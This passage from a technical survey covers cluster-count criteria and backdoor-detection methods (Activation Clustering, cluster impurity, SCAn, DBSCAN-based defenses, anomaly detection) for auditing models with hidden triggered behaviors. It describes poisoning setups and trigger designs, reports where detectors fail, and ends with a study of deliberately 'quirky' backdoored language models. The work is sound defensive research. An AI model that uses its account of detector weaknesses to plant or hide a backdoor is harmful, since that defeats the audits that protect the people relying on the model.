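Celeux and colleagues illustrate the difference between BIC and ICL with 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, described by their duration and the wait until the next one. The plot shows two obvious clusters. ICL clearly selects two components, while BIC narrowly selects three. The third component apparently corrects for one cluster's departure from normality.

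ICL may not converge to the true number of components, even with unlimited data from a Gaussian mixture. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* (2012) argues that this is no drawback, because the relevant number of classes can differ from the number of components. An auditor has reason to agree, because splitting a group of ordinary prompts into two overlapping pieces adds a lot of entropy, while giving a distant hidden group its own component adds almost none. However, Celeux and colleagues warn that in many situations the entropy term is too small to offset BIC's tendency to select too many components.

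### Silhouettes and gap statistics

Several other criteria use only distances and assume no particular distribution. The silhouette of point i is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

where a(i) is its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b(i) is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 indicate a compact, isolated cluster. The auditor chooses the K with the highest average silhouette, but K = 1 has no silhouette, so this criterion cannot conclude that the pool contains only one group.

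The average silhouette is insensitive to rare groups. Each silhouette lies between −1 and 1, so the 100 triggered prompts in the running example can change the average by at most 0.002 through their own scores. A new cluster also tends to lower the scores of ordinary prompts near it, because it may become the nearest cluster other than their own. Noise in many dimensions also pushes silhouettes toward zero. At a separation of 6, a perfect division into two round groups gives a typical silhouette of about 0.4 in ten dimensions but 0.002 in 4,096.

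The elbow method and the gap statistic both choose the number of clusters K using the within-cluster sum of squares W_K, which k-means minimizes. The elbow method picks the K beyond which W_K falls only slowly. The gap statistic compares log W_K with its average on reference data spread uniformly over the same range and, in its simplest form, picks the K where log W_K is furthest below that average.

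Isolating a rare group hardly changes W_K. In the running example, isolating 100 prompts at a separation of 6 lowers it by about 3,600. If the ordinary prompts form one round group, splitting them in half lowers W_K by about 64,000, so k-means with two clusters will split them instead of isolating the hidden group. Neither method can then count the hidden group, because k-means never returned it as a cluster.

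*Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested all three criteria on simulated groups with skewed shapes. In two or three dimensions, each criterion gave the wrong number of groups in at least 40% of the data sets, usually too few. The elbow method still did best overall on six real blood-cell data sets, so these simpler criteria can work well when the groups are large and few.

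### Eigengaps and parallel analysis

For a similarity graph, the usual criterion is the eigengap. Each group with no links to the rest of the pool adds a zero eigenvalue to the graph Laplacian, so the auditor sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and chooses the K with the largest gap between the Kth and (K+1)th eigenvalues.

Stray links affect rare groups most. If a small group of m prompts has links to the rest of the pool with a total similarity of c, it contributes an eigenvalue of roughly c/m. Links totaling 10 raise the eigenvalue of a group of 1,000 prompts to about 0.01, but they raise that of a group of 10 to about 1, which may no longer be below the gap, so the group may be missed. Isolated prompts can instead be miscounted as groups, since each one adds an eigenvalue near zero. Topics that divide into subtopics can also produce several gaps, and the largest may reflect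 only the broadest topics.

Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix with those of shuffled data. The auditor shuffles each coordinate independently across prompts, which destroys any correlation between coordinates, and recomputes the eigenvalues. The auditor repeats this many times, then counts how many of the original eigenvalues exceed, say, 95% of the shuffled values at the same rank.

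This procedure estimates the number of directions with structure rather than the number of groups. The means of K groups usually span K − 1 directions, but three groups whose means lie on a line span only one. Continuous variation, such as in prompt length or formality, adds directions without adding groups. Parallel analysis can't detect a direction that PCA misses, so under uniform noise the group of 100 would still need a separation of about 14.

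### Stability and density

A good clustering should change little when the data change slightly. To test this for each candidate K, the auditor clusters many random subsamples and measures how well the results agree on the prompts they share. The auditor then chooses the K with the best agreement. Overall agreement has the same weakness as the average silhouette, since it can be nearly perfect even when a group of 100 prompts appears in some runs and not in others.

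Checking each cluster separately is more useful. For every cluster in the full pool, the auditor finds the closest match in each subsample and records the overlap. This gives a small cluster its own score, although a half-sample would contain only about five of the ten prompts in the rarest group. A stable cluster is not necessarily a separate group, because k-means may split a long, continuous cloud of points at the same place every time.

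Density-based methods don't require the auditor to choose K. DBSCAN, a standard algorithm, treats a point as a core point if enough others lie within a fixed radius. It joins core points within that radius of one another into clusters and leaves isolated points unassigned as noise. HDBSCAN, a later version, considers all radii and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them. The auditor supplies a minimum cluster size, and the algorithm determines the number of clusters from the data.

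This suits an audit because a skewed or curved group can remain one cluster and stray prompts don't need a cluster of their own. The minimum cluster size is also easier to choose than K, since it is the smallest group the auditor is willing to look for. But a minimum of 50 excludes the behavior with ten triggered prompts, while a minimum of ten may let in many small accidental clusters.

A rare group also needs its own peak in the density. For two round groups of equal spread, the true density has a second peak only if the separation exceeds about 4.1 for the group of 1,000, 4.7 for the group of 100 and 5.2 for the group of ten. These thresholds don't depend on the number of dimensions, but they assume the auditor knows the density exactly. Estimating density from distances is very unreliable in thousands of noisy dimensions, so the auditor would have to project the activations onto fewer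 dimensions first.

### Putting a prior on the number of groups

Bayesian methods treat the number of components, K, as an unknown. In a mixture of finite mixtures, the analyst chooses a prior distribution over the positive integers for K. Given K, the components' weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. The components' parameters come from another prior. The model then gives a posterior probability for every K.

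A Dirichlet process mixture assumes infinitely many components, of which a finite pool uses only some. One way to generate the weights is to break a stick of length 1 repeatedly. The first component gets a random fraction B₁ of the stick, the second gets a fraction B₂ of what remains, and so on:

πₖ = Bₖ (1 − B₁)(1 − B₂) ⋯ (1 − Bₖ₋₁).

Each fraction broken off the stick comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, where the concentration parameter α controls how quickly the stick runs out. The expected number of clusters in a pool of n prompts grows roughly like α log n. For 100,000 prompts, the expected number before seeing any activations is about 12 with α = 1 and about 93 with α = 10.

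Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, explain that the two priors also favor different cluster sizes. A mixture of finite mixtures favors clusters of similar size, while a Dirichlet process favors a few large clusters and many very small ones. An auditor would expect something closer to the second pattern, but the difference matters little for well-separated groups. For example, 100,000 prompts could be split evenly in two or into groups of 99,990 and ten. With a uniform prior on the weights, the ratio of the even split's prior probability to the uneven split's is about 2,500 times as large under the mixture of finite mixtures as under the Dirichlet process. That is a difference of about 8 on the log scale, whereas ten prompts at a separation of 6 contribute evidence of about 180 before penalties.

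If the components have the right shape and the mixture is identifiable, a mixture of finite mixtures is consistent, meaning that its posterior concentrates on the true number of components as the data grow. A Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed α is typically inconsistent because it keeps adding tiny extra clusters. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that giving α its own prior can restore consistency for certain classes of finite mixtures. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022), it is unclear whether this result covers multivariate Gaussian components with unknown covariances.

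The extra clusters may be easy to remove in practice. Chaumeny and colleagues simulated 50 data sets of 10,000 points from four Gaussian groups, the smallest containing about 100 points. The Dirichlet process posterior often favored more than four clusters. But when they chose the clustering with the smallest average distance from the posterior samples, measured by variation of information, it had exactly four clusters every time.

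Priors can determine whether a small group appears. Celeux and colleagues fitted four components to a set of enzyme measurements under two priors on the weights. Under one prior, the fourth component came from splitting the largest cluster, while under the other it was a new group containing 1.2% of the data. The two fits had very similar overall densities, both close to that of the three-component fit.

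### When the groups have the wrong shape

All these consistency results assume that the real groups have exactly the shape of the model's components. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved what happens to a mixture of finite mixtures when they do not. Suppose the data come from a distribution f₀ that no finite mixture of the model's components matches exactly, though mixtures with enough components can come arbitrarily close. Then, for every finite k,

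P(K = k | x₁, …, xₙ) → 0 as n → ∞.

As more data arrive, the posterior shifts to larger and larger numbers of clusters rather than settling on one that is slightly too high. The theorem applies however small the mismatch is.

The proof has two steps.

1. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on densities arbitrarily close to f₀. This follows from a classical theorem of Lorraine Schwartz, because the prior gives some probability to mixtures that are as close to f₀ as desired.
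2. For any fixed k, mixtures of at most k components cannot come arbitrarily close to f₀. If they could, some sequence of them would converge to f₀, and the limit would itself be a mixture of at most k components, which contradicts the assumption about f₀.

The second step requires the mixtures to be identifiable and each component to become either infinitely flat or infinitely concentrated as its parameters approach the extremes of their range. Gaussian components with unknown means and covariances satisfy these conditions.

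Capping K doesn't solve the problem, since the posterior then typically concentrates on the cap. Criteria like BIC behave similarly. Nguyen and Nguyen show that when the penalty per data point shrinks to zero, the criterion eventually selects a number of components that gives the closest fit among those allowed. If each extra component improves the fit, that number is the maximum. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) explains that this happens because the penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only like log n.

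A single skewed group is enough to cause this. Suppose the auditor's pool contains no hidden behaviors, and the ordinary prompts form one group in ten dimensions, exactly normal in nine directions and slightly skewed in the tenth. Skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean measured in standard deviations, is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one. When the skewness γ is small, the log density under the best single Gaussian is lower than the true log density by an average of about γ²/12 per prompt.

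A second component can recover most of this loss, for example by holding 21% of the prompts with its mean about 1.5 standard deviations from that of the first. For 100,000 prompts, the total gain exceeds BIC's requirement of 380 once the skewness γ is above about 0.21, and a skew that small would be hard to see in a histogram. With a million prompts, a skewness of 0.07 is enough. The auditor would then find two clusters where there is one group, and collecting more prompts would make this false result more certain.

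Misspecification can also keep a hidden group from getting its own component. Giving the group of 100 at a separation of 6 its own component improves the fit by about 0.01 per prompt, averaged over the whole pool. Using a component to model a skewness of 0.35 in one direction of the ordinary group improves the fit by about as much, so with a stronger skew, the next component would go to the ordinary group first.

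In experiments, the count also grows at ordinary sample sizes. Cai and colleagues generated between 50 and 10,000 points from one or two groups with Laplace distributions, and the number of Gaussian components their model inferred kept rising with the sample size. It also rose when 99% of the data came from a Gaussian mixture and 1% from a Laplace distribution. For gene activity in mouse brain cells, the model inferred the accepted number of cell types from a sample of 100 cells but more and more components from larger samples, up to the full set of about 3,000.

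The error in the cluster count depends on how poorly the components fit the data. Chaumeny and colleagues reanalyzed the mouse data, which has seven known cell types, using the ten most variable genes. Full covariances gave eight clusters, while diagonal covariances gave 16 or 18, depending on the prior. The researchers suggest that misspecification mostly splits real groups, which leaves the clusters interpretable. But a nearly correct count doesn't imply that the clusters are correct. Even with full covariances, the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the known types and about 0 for chance agreement, was at most 0.38.

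Clustering may be especially prone to overestimating the number of clusters when the data are activations. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (2025) studies data in which each item is a curve measured at many points. It reports that when the model wrongly treats errors as independent, more measurements per item tend to make the overestimate worse. An auditor who fits diagonal covariances to 4,096 coordinates makes a similar assumption.

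### Tolerating a poor fit

One remedy is to use more flexible components. In simulations with two true groups and 200 points, *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) found that models with normal errors tended to select too many groups when the data were not normal. Models with heavy-tailed t-distributed errors, or with an error distribution estimated from the data, selected two in most cases. These components reduce the mismatch, but the theorem of Cai and colleagues still applies to any that remains.

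Miller and Dunson instead tolerate a mismatch of a chosen size. Their coarsened posterior asks which parameters are plausible if the observed data are only close to data from the model. In practice, they approximate it by raising the likelihood to the power

α / (n + α),

where α here sets the tolerance, roughly an average misfit of 1/α per point. However large the pool is, the analysis then behaves as though it had no more than α points. For data from two skewed groups, the ordinary posterior moved to ever larger numbers, while the coarsened posterior settled on two.

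Coarsening is a serious problem for rare behaviors. With α = 1,000 and 100,000 prompts, each prompt counts for about a hundredth of its usual weight, so the three hidden behaviors in the running example would count as about 10, 1 and 0.1 prompts. A tolerance large enough to allow a misfit of 0.01 per prompt would also allow leaving out the group of 100 at a separation of 6.

Coarsening also applies one tolerance to the whole mixture. Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, simulated 10,000 points from two equally large skewed groups. BIC selected too many components both when the groups were equally skewed and when one was much more skewed. The coarsened posterior did well in the first case but split the more skewed group in the second.

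Li and Huggins therefore measure the misfit of each component separately. In the later version by Li and colleagues, the auditor assigns the points to components, estimates the discrepancy Dₖ between component k and the points assigned to it, and computes

R(K) = Σₖ max(0, Dₖ − ρ).

The criterion selects the smallest K that minimizes R, which counts a component's misfit only if it exceeds the tolerance ρ. Li and colleagues prove that this method finds the correct number of groups in large samples if ρ is set to the largest misfit among the true groups and every model with fewer components fits badly enough.

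Checking each component separately makes rare groups easier to detect. Suppose the ordinary prompts form 50 groups of about 2,000, and the 100 triggered prompts join one of them at a separation of 6. They would make up about 5% of that group and raise its misfit by about 0.3 per prompt, compared with 0.01 across the whole pool.

The chosen K then depends on the tolerance ρ. Li and colleagues suggest calibrating ρ on similar data with known groups, or plotting R for many values of ρ and choosing the first K that remains best over a wide range of those values. On the blood-cell data, the best ρ was about 1.16. If activations needed a ρ that large, the criterion would miss the hidden group in this example.

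### Merging and overestimating

The auditor can also accept the extra components and merge those that belong together. One common procedure starts with the number of components BIC selects and repeatedly merges the pair whose merger most reduces the entropy of the assignments. Several overlapping components can then describe one skewed group, while a distant hidden group remains separate. Other methods merge or discard clusters because they are small. Chaumeny and colleagues describe one that provably corrects the excess clusters of a Dirichlet process mixture. In an audit, however, a rule based on size could remove the clusters that contain hidden behaviors.

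The simplest approach is to set K high and inspect every cluster. The auditor then needs only an upper bound on the number of groups, and splitting an ordinary topic into five clusters mostly just adds to the reading. With 500 clusters and ten prompts from each, the auditor would read 5,000 prompts instead of 100,000. The auditor would also have to count the behaviors by reading these prompts.

K must still be high enough for the algorithm to isolate the rare groups. In a ten-dimensional projection, again with 50 round ordinary groups of about 2,000 prompts, splitting one group in half lowers the k-means sum of squares by about 1,300. Isolating 100 triggered prompts at a separation of 6 lowers it by about 3,400, so the best division into 51 clusters would isolate them. Isolating ten prompts lowers it by only about 360. This exceeds the reduction from splitting an ordinary cluster only once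 those clusters have shrunk to about 560 prompts each, which takes roughly 175 clusters.

Stray prompts increase this number further. Giving a separate cluster to a single prompt 20 standard deviations from its group's mean lowers the sum of squares by about 400, slightly more than giving one to the whole group of ten. If the pool contains hundreds of such prompts, k-means would isolate them first, and the auditor would need hundreds more clusters to reach the rarest behavior.

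## Clustering the training data of backdoored classifiers

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers first tested whether clustering activations could expose backdoors in classifiers, mostly of images. When poisoned examples made up 15% or more of a class, their activations usually formed a group that a simple algorithm could separate almost perfectly, unless the trigger was faint or worked only on inputs from one class. But these conditions were easier than those of an audit of a finished language model. The defender had the poisoned training data, with a label for every example, and some of the methods assumed at most two groups per class. When researchers used a statistical criterion to set the number of groups, clustering often split clean classes too.

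Labels let the defender search one class at a time. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes the poisoned share of a whole training set from the poisoned share of a single class, which can be far larger. Suppose 800 of 40,000 traffic-sign images, or 2%, contain a trigger. If there are 43 classes and all 800 images are added to one class of average size, they make up nearly half of it. An auditor with a pool of unlabeled prompts can't concentrate a rare behavior this way.

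### Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, needs no trusted set. It has six steps.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Divide the activations by label.
4. Reduce each class to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
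5. Run k-means on each class with K = 2.
6. Test the two clusters for poison.

Using six or fourteen dimensions gave about the same results as ten. Chen and colleagues also tried Gaussian mixtures and DBSCAN, but found k-means the best for speed and accuracy.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, so the last step has to decide. In the most reliable test, exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the examples left out. If they are clean, the new network should give most of them their own label. If they are poisoned, the new network has not learned the trigger and should mostly assign them to the class they originally came from. The score is

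ExRe = l / p,

where l is the number of examples that receive their own label and p is the number that receive the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they inverted some pixels in a corner and labeled each altered digit as the next digit up. In LISA, a set of traffic signs, they added a sticky note to stop signs and labeled them as speed limit signs. In a set of movie reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeled them negative.

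When 10% of each digit class was poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, and the results were nearly identical at 15% and 33%. Accuracy was 100% for traffic signs at 15% and 33%, and for reviews at 10%. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits was only 58.6% accurate at 10%, so the separation came mainly from the network's processing. Chen and colleagues did not test traffic signs at 10% or less because they could not create a working backdoor with so little poison.

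The experiment with reviews is the closest to an audit. The two clusters contained 4,798 and 479 reviews. Chen and colleagues summarized each cluster with a topic model, which lists words that tend to occur together. The signature came first in both topics for the smaller cluster, so someone who knew nothing about the trigger could have found it by reading either list.

The method also worked when classes were varied and the poison came from several sources. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, accuracy was 99.9%. It was 100% for a class of assorted warning signs poisoned with both stop signs and speed limit signs. The researchers suggest that training requires the network to distinguish the source classes from the target class, but not a 7 from an 8 once the two share a label, so differences within a class stay small.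 This explanation is less encouraging for language models, which need to represent many of the differences between ordinary prompts.

Because K was always 2, these experiments could not show whether clustering can count backdoors. The large share of poison also made the task easier for k-means. If the clean examples form one round group, the best division into two clusters isolates a poisoned share w only if, roughly,

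w(1 − w)Δ² > 2/π.

The right-hand side is the reduction in variance from splitting the clean group in half instead. The required separation is about 2.7 when 10% of the class is poisoned, but about 25 when 0.1% is.

### Deciding whether a class has one group or two

Exclusionary reclassification worked for all ten classes that Chen and colleagues examined in both clean and poisoned versions. No poisoned cluster scored above 0.13, and no clean one scored below 3.5. However, the test requires retraining the network and works only if the poisoned examples are mislabeled. An auditor with a finished language model usually can't retrain it, and the prompts in the pool have no labels.

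Two tests that need less computation were less reliable. The first compares cluster sizes, because k-means should split a clean class roughly in half but a poisoned class into a larger and a smaller cluster. However, two of the clean classes split 70/30, almost the same as the warning-sign class, which was 30% poison and split 71/29.

The second test uses the average silhouette. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison, even though k-means had separated its poisoned images perfectly. A correct split into two groups can therefore score no higher than a clean class. Chen and colleagues also used the gap statistic to compare one cluster with two, but report that it was "largely unsuccessful".

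### Cluster impurity

A defense called cluster impurity estimates the number of clusters from the data. *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers* introduced it, and Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) compared it with earlier methods in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. For each class, the defense fits a Gaussian mixture with full covariances to the last hidden layer's activations, without projecting them onto fewer dimensions, and uses BIC to select the number of components.

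On MNIST, BIC chose one component for each clean class and two for each poisoned class, so an auditor could detect the backdoor from the count alone. On CIFAR-10, with one of the ten classes poisoned, the same pattern would have given 11 components, but BIC chose 18. Only one of the 18 stood out as poisoned in the test that follows, so the other 17 reflected mostly ordinary variation.

To find the poisoned cluster, the defender slightly blurs every training image and checks whether the network's label changes. Blurring weakens a small trigger, so a poisoned image tends to revert to its original class, while most clean images keep their label. A cluster's impurity is the share of its images whose label changes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one cluster had a much higher impurity than the rest, and Miller and colleagues set the impurity threshold at 10%.

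To compare detection methods, Miller and colleagues changed one pixel in 1,000 images of airplanes, labeled them as birds, and added them to the 5,000 real bird images. They repeated this with six trigger strengths. Cluster impurity found between 96% and 99% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of the clean ones. Activation Clustering found between 62% and 85%, even though they gave it the poisoned class and the cluster to remove. At one strength, it also removed 1,800 of the 5,000 real bird images. Spectral Signatures found between 44% and 67% and discarded half of all clean images.

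The poisoned images made up 17% of the bird class, a larger share than in some of the successful MNIST experiments, so a large share is not enough for Activation Clustering to work if the trigger is faint. The poisoned activations lay close together, but clean activations surrounded them when Miller and colleagues projected the data onto a few dimensions. They suggest that cluster impurity did better partly because it keeps every dimension, including some low-variance ones that may distinguish poisoned from clean data. The results for SPECTRE, which also depended on directions where clean images varied little, support this explanation.

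The blur test works only for triggers that blurring disrupts. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, tried a trigger that gradually brightens the image from one side to the other, and cluster impurity had an average AUROC of 0.178, far worse than guessing. For a language model, an auditor might paraphrase the prompts instead, but this would disrupt only triggers that depend on exact wording, such as a fixed phrase, and would miss a trigger based on topic.

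Miller and colleagues doubt that an unusual cluster is grounds for suspicion when the data have no labels. If a reference set of clean data is available, they suggest fitting a mixture to it and using BIC to test whether the suspect data need an additional component. The auditor can then test for a new group without knowing how many ordinary groups exist. But the reference set must cover the same ordinary variation as the suspect data, because any topic missing from the reference set will look new.

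### A BIC-based defense against mislabeled data

*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) uses BIC both to choose the number of components and to identify the poisoned data. It targets mislabeled examples that lower a classifier's overall accuracy and explicitly excludes backdoors. It is still informative because it shows how many components BIC selects for clean data and what happens when BIC is also used to identify suspicious groups.

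The method has five steps.

1. Fit a mixture to each class, using BIC to choose the number of components.
2. For each component, calculate how the total BIC would change if its examples moved to whichever components fit them best, in any class. The component can either disappear or keep the examples that still fit its own class best.
3. Make the one change that lowers the total BIC the most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no change lowers it.
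5. Remove every example that has moved to another class.

The defender needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the poisoned share. On five CIFAR-10 classes, the method found between 91% and 94% of the mislabeled images, but its false positive rate rose from 2.7% with no poisoned images to 16% at the highest poisoning level. On STL-10, another photo dataset, it found between 80% and 91% of them, with a false positive rate of at most 0.3%.

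Using BIC, Li, Miller and colleagues found 11 to 15 components in each clean CIFAR-10 class and 27 or 28 in each clean MNIST class. Miller and colleagues had found one per clean MNIST class, but they fitted full covariances to a network's activations, whereas Li, Miller and colleagues fitted diagonal covariances to raw pixels. Both studies used activations for CIFAR-10, yet diagonal covariances still gave 65 components for five clean classes, compared with 18 for all ten classes with full covariances. The networks also differed, so the covariances may not explain the whole gap, but the mouse-cell data showed the same pattern.

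The method treats a data set as poisoned if any component changes or any example moves to another class. By this rule, all of the study's five clean data sets except STL-10 would count as poisoned, so an auditor relying on it would report attacks that never happened. In a clean set of about 17,500 emails, the method flagged 789 that fit the spam and non-spam mixtures about equally well. Removing them slightly improved the classifier, so the mistakes did little harm in this case.

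### SCAn

Some backdoors are source-specific: their trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Demon in the Variant* that the activations of inputs carrying such a trigger depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger, and overlap much more with normal activations. They tested Activation Clustering on 1,376 traffic-sign networks with source-specific backdoors. At the threshold that caught 95% of poisoned classes, the method also flagged 77.5% of clean ones. At the same detection rate, it flagged no clean classes when the backdoors worked on images from any class.

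Their own defense, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer or SCAn, assumes that an activation r from class t has the form

r = μₜ + ε,

where μₜ is the same for the whole class and ε is variation with the same distribution in every class. In traffic signs, for example, lighting and viewing angle might affect every type of sign in a similar way. SCAn then tests whether each class is better described by one Gaussian or two.

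1. Estimate the covariance S of the variation from a small set of clean images from all classes.
2. For each class in the training data, fit one Gaussian with covariance S.
3. Fit two Gaussians with different means, μ₁ and μ₂, and the same covariance S. Start from a random division, then alternately estimate the means and reassign the examples.
4. Compute the likelihood-ratio statistic Jₜ = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)], where the sum runs over the examples in the class and μⱼ is the mean of the group that contains r.
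5. Flag a class if its statistic is more than about 7.4 standard deviations from the median across classes, using an estimate of the standard deviation that a few extreme classes can't distort.

Tang and colleagues justify the test with the usual chi-squared distribution, which does not hold when testing for an extra mixture component. However, the final score compares each class with the others, so the chi-squared adjustment cancels out. Splitting even a clean class in two brings its points closer to their group means, so the score uses the other classes to estimate how large that improvement normally is. This works only if most classes are clean.

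Because the classes share a covariance, SCAn only has to estimate the means for each class. Like SPECTRE's whitening, the shared covariance also gives more weight to small shifts in directions where clean images hardly vary. In a plot of the first two principal components, the triggered and normal images from a source-specific backdoor are mixed together. SCAn could still separate them, so the two groups still differed outside the directions of greatest variance.

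SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean traffic-sign classes at the threshold that detected 95% of classes with source-specific backdoors. On CIFAR-10, it flagged none of the clean classes, while Activation Clustering flagged 21%. SCAn also identified the poisoned class in networks trained on faces and on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs.

These results depend on clean data. In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues used a clean set 10% as large as the data set, and they found that 0.3% was enough to detect a single backdoor. More backdoors required more clean data. With 1%, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the network had eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. With 18%, it could handle triggers aimed at 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes. SCAn was not given the number of backdoors in advance, but each backdoor was in its own class, so SCAn never had to separate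 one backdoor from another.

Tang and colleagues also tried SCAn on images arriving one at a time, and estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognize more. SCAn was also too slow for Guo and colleagues to include in their tests on a network with 9,216-dimensional activations, taking more than seven days on one training set.

With a language model, an auditor could divide the prompts by topic instead of by class, but SCAn's assumption would then hold only if prompts about cooking varied in the same way as prompts about code. If one topic were more varied than the rest, dividing it in two would produce a larger improvement, and SCAn might flag it even though it contained no hidden behavior.

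### Smaller shares of poison

Guo et al. (2023) compared these defenses across a wide range of poisoning rates. The table gives the AUROC for MNIST networks with a small square trigger, averaged over target classes. The last column shows results for their own method, which uses DBSCAN.

| Poisoned share of the class | Activation Clustering | Cluster impurity | SCAn | DBSCAN method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
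| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.876 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.953 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

When 2.5% of the images were poisoned, or roughly 150 among 6,000 clean ones, Activation Clustering was little better than guessing. Its score at 9.6% is well below the near-perfect result that Chen and colleagues reported at 10%. The two experiments used different networks, and Guo and colleagues took poisoned images from all nine other digits instead of one and judged clusters by size rather than by exclusionary reclassification. When more than half the images are poisoned, Activation Clustering and SCAn mistake the clean images for the poisoned ones because both methods assume that the smaller group is poisoned.

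A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the defender can choose a working threshold. Guo and colleagues set each method's threshold on clean images, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. At that threshold, Activation Clustering found none of the poison when the poison share was 35.9%, despite an AUROC of 0.998, because the poisoned cluster was too large to look suspicious. No single threshold worked for every share, and a defender doesn't know the share in advance.

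Their own method projects each class's activations onto two dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear technique that tends to keep neighboring points together, and then clusters them with DBSCAN. It also needs a small set of clean examples. Clean classes often split into several clusters here too, so a second step tests each cluster. The defender subtracts the mean activation of clean examples in the class from the cluster's mean, then adds the difference to the activations of clean images from other classes. If the network now assigns nearly all of those images to the cluster's class, the cluster counts as poisoned.

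This test checks whether the shift in activations produces the backdoor's behavior, so it doesn't depend on the size of the cluster or the appearance of the trigger. At a poisoned share of 2.5%, the method found 91% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of about 5%. That share is still 25 times that of the 100 triggered prompts in the running example. The test is also easier for a classifier than for a language model, because the classifier's backdoor behavior is always to output the label of the class that contains the cluster. With a language model, an auditor could add the shift to the activations of ordinary prompts, but would then have to read the responses to find out what had changed.

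## Anomaly detection in language models

An auditor who has a set of inputs on which the model behaves normally can look for hidden behaviors without estimating how many there are. An anomaly detector learns from those inputs what normal processing looks like and flags inputs that depart from it. In tests on language models with planted behaviors, detectors that used one model's activations were perfect on some tasks and little better than guessing on others. Two newer methods, one that perturbs the model's weights and one that compares the model with a second model, worked on a wider range of behaviors. Both require more computation, and neither shows how many distinct behaviors it has detected.

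### Modeling normal processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for anomalies in how a model produces an output instead of in the output itself. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu described the goal as taking a fingerprint of the reasoning a model uses in training, then checking that the model uses the same kind of reasoning in deployment. If it doesn't, the operator takes the model offline.

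In an audit, anomaly detection relies on a trusted set instead of assuming that the auditor can estimate the number of groups. Like the clean reference set that Miller and colleagues suggest, the trusted set must cover the ordinary variation in the audit pool. It should contain few or no triggered prompts, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows the trigger. The audit pool must still contain triggered prompts, and the detector returns them in a single ranked list that doesn't show how many behaviors they represent.

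The simplest anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, with the mean and covariance estimated from the trusted set. It treats all normal activations as one cluster, so it can miss anomalies if the trusted set has several. For example, if half the trusted prompts are prose and half are code, an activation midway between the two clusters can score as less anomalous than a typical activation from either.

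The local outlier factor avoids this problem by comparing each point only with its neighbors. For a new activation x and a chosen number of neighbors k, it works as follows.

1. For every trusted point o, let r(o) be the distance from o to its kth nearest trusted neighbor.
2. Define the reachability distance from x to o as the larger of r(o) and ‖x − o‖.
3. Let ρ(x) be 1 divided by the average reachability distance from x to its k nearest trusted points. This measures how densely trusted points surround x.
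4. Compute ρ(o) in the same way for each of those k points, take the average, and divide it by ρ(x).

A result near 1 means x lies in a region about as dense as its neighbors' regions, and a much larger result means x is isolated. The trusted set can contain any number of groups of varying density. Triggered prompts don't look normal just because they cluster tightly, since only trusted points count as neighbors.

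Both scores add up noise from every dimension. Suppose the trusted activations are round and Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and the auditor knows their mean and covariance exactly. Ranking prompts by Mahalanobis distance then gives an AUROC of only about 0.61 for a hidden behavior at a separation of 6, and reaching 0.95 requires a separation of about 15. A detector can do much better if it learns which direction distinguishes the hidden behavior, but it can learn this only from the suspect data.

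### The quirky-model study

The study by Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is the most direct test of these scores on language models. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B to be "quirky", so that each model gives its best answer when a prompt mentions Alice and follows a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. One task asks whether a character thinks that a city's population exceeds some number. Others include arithmetic, science questions, sentiment, and inference from one sentence to another.

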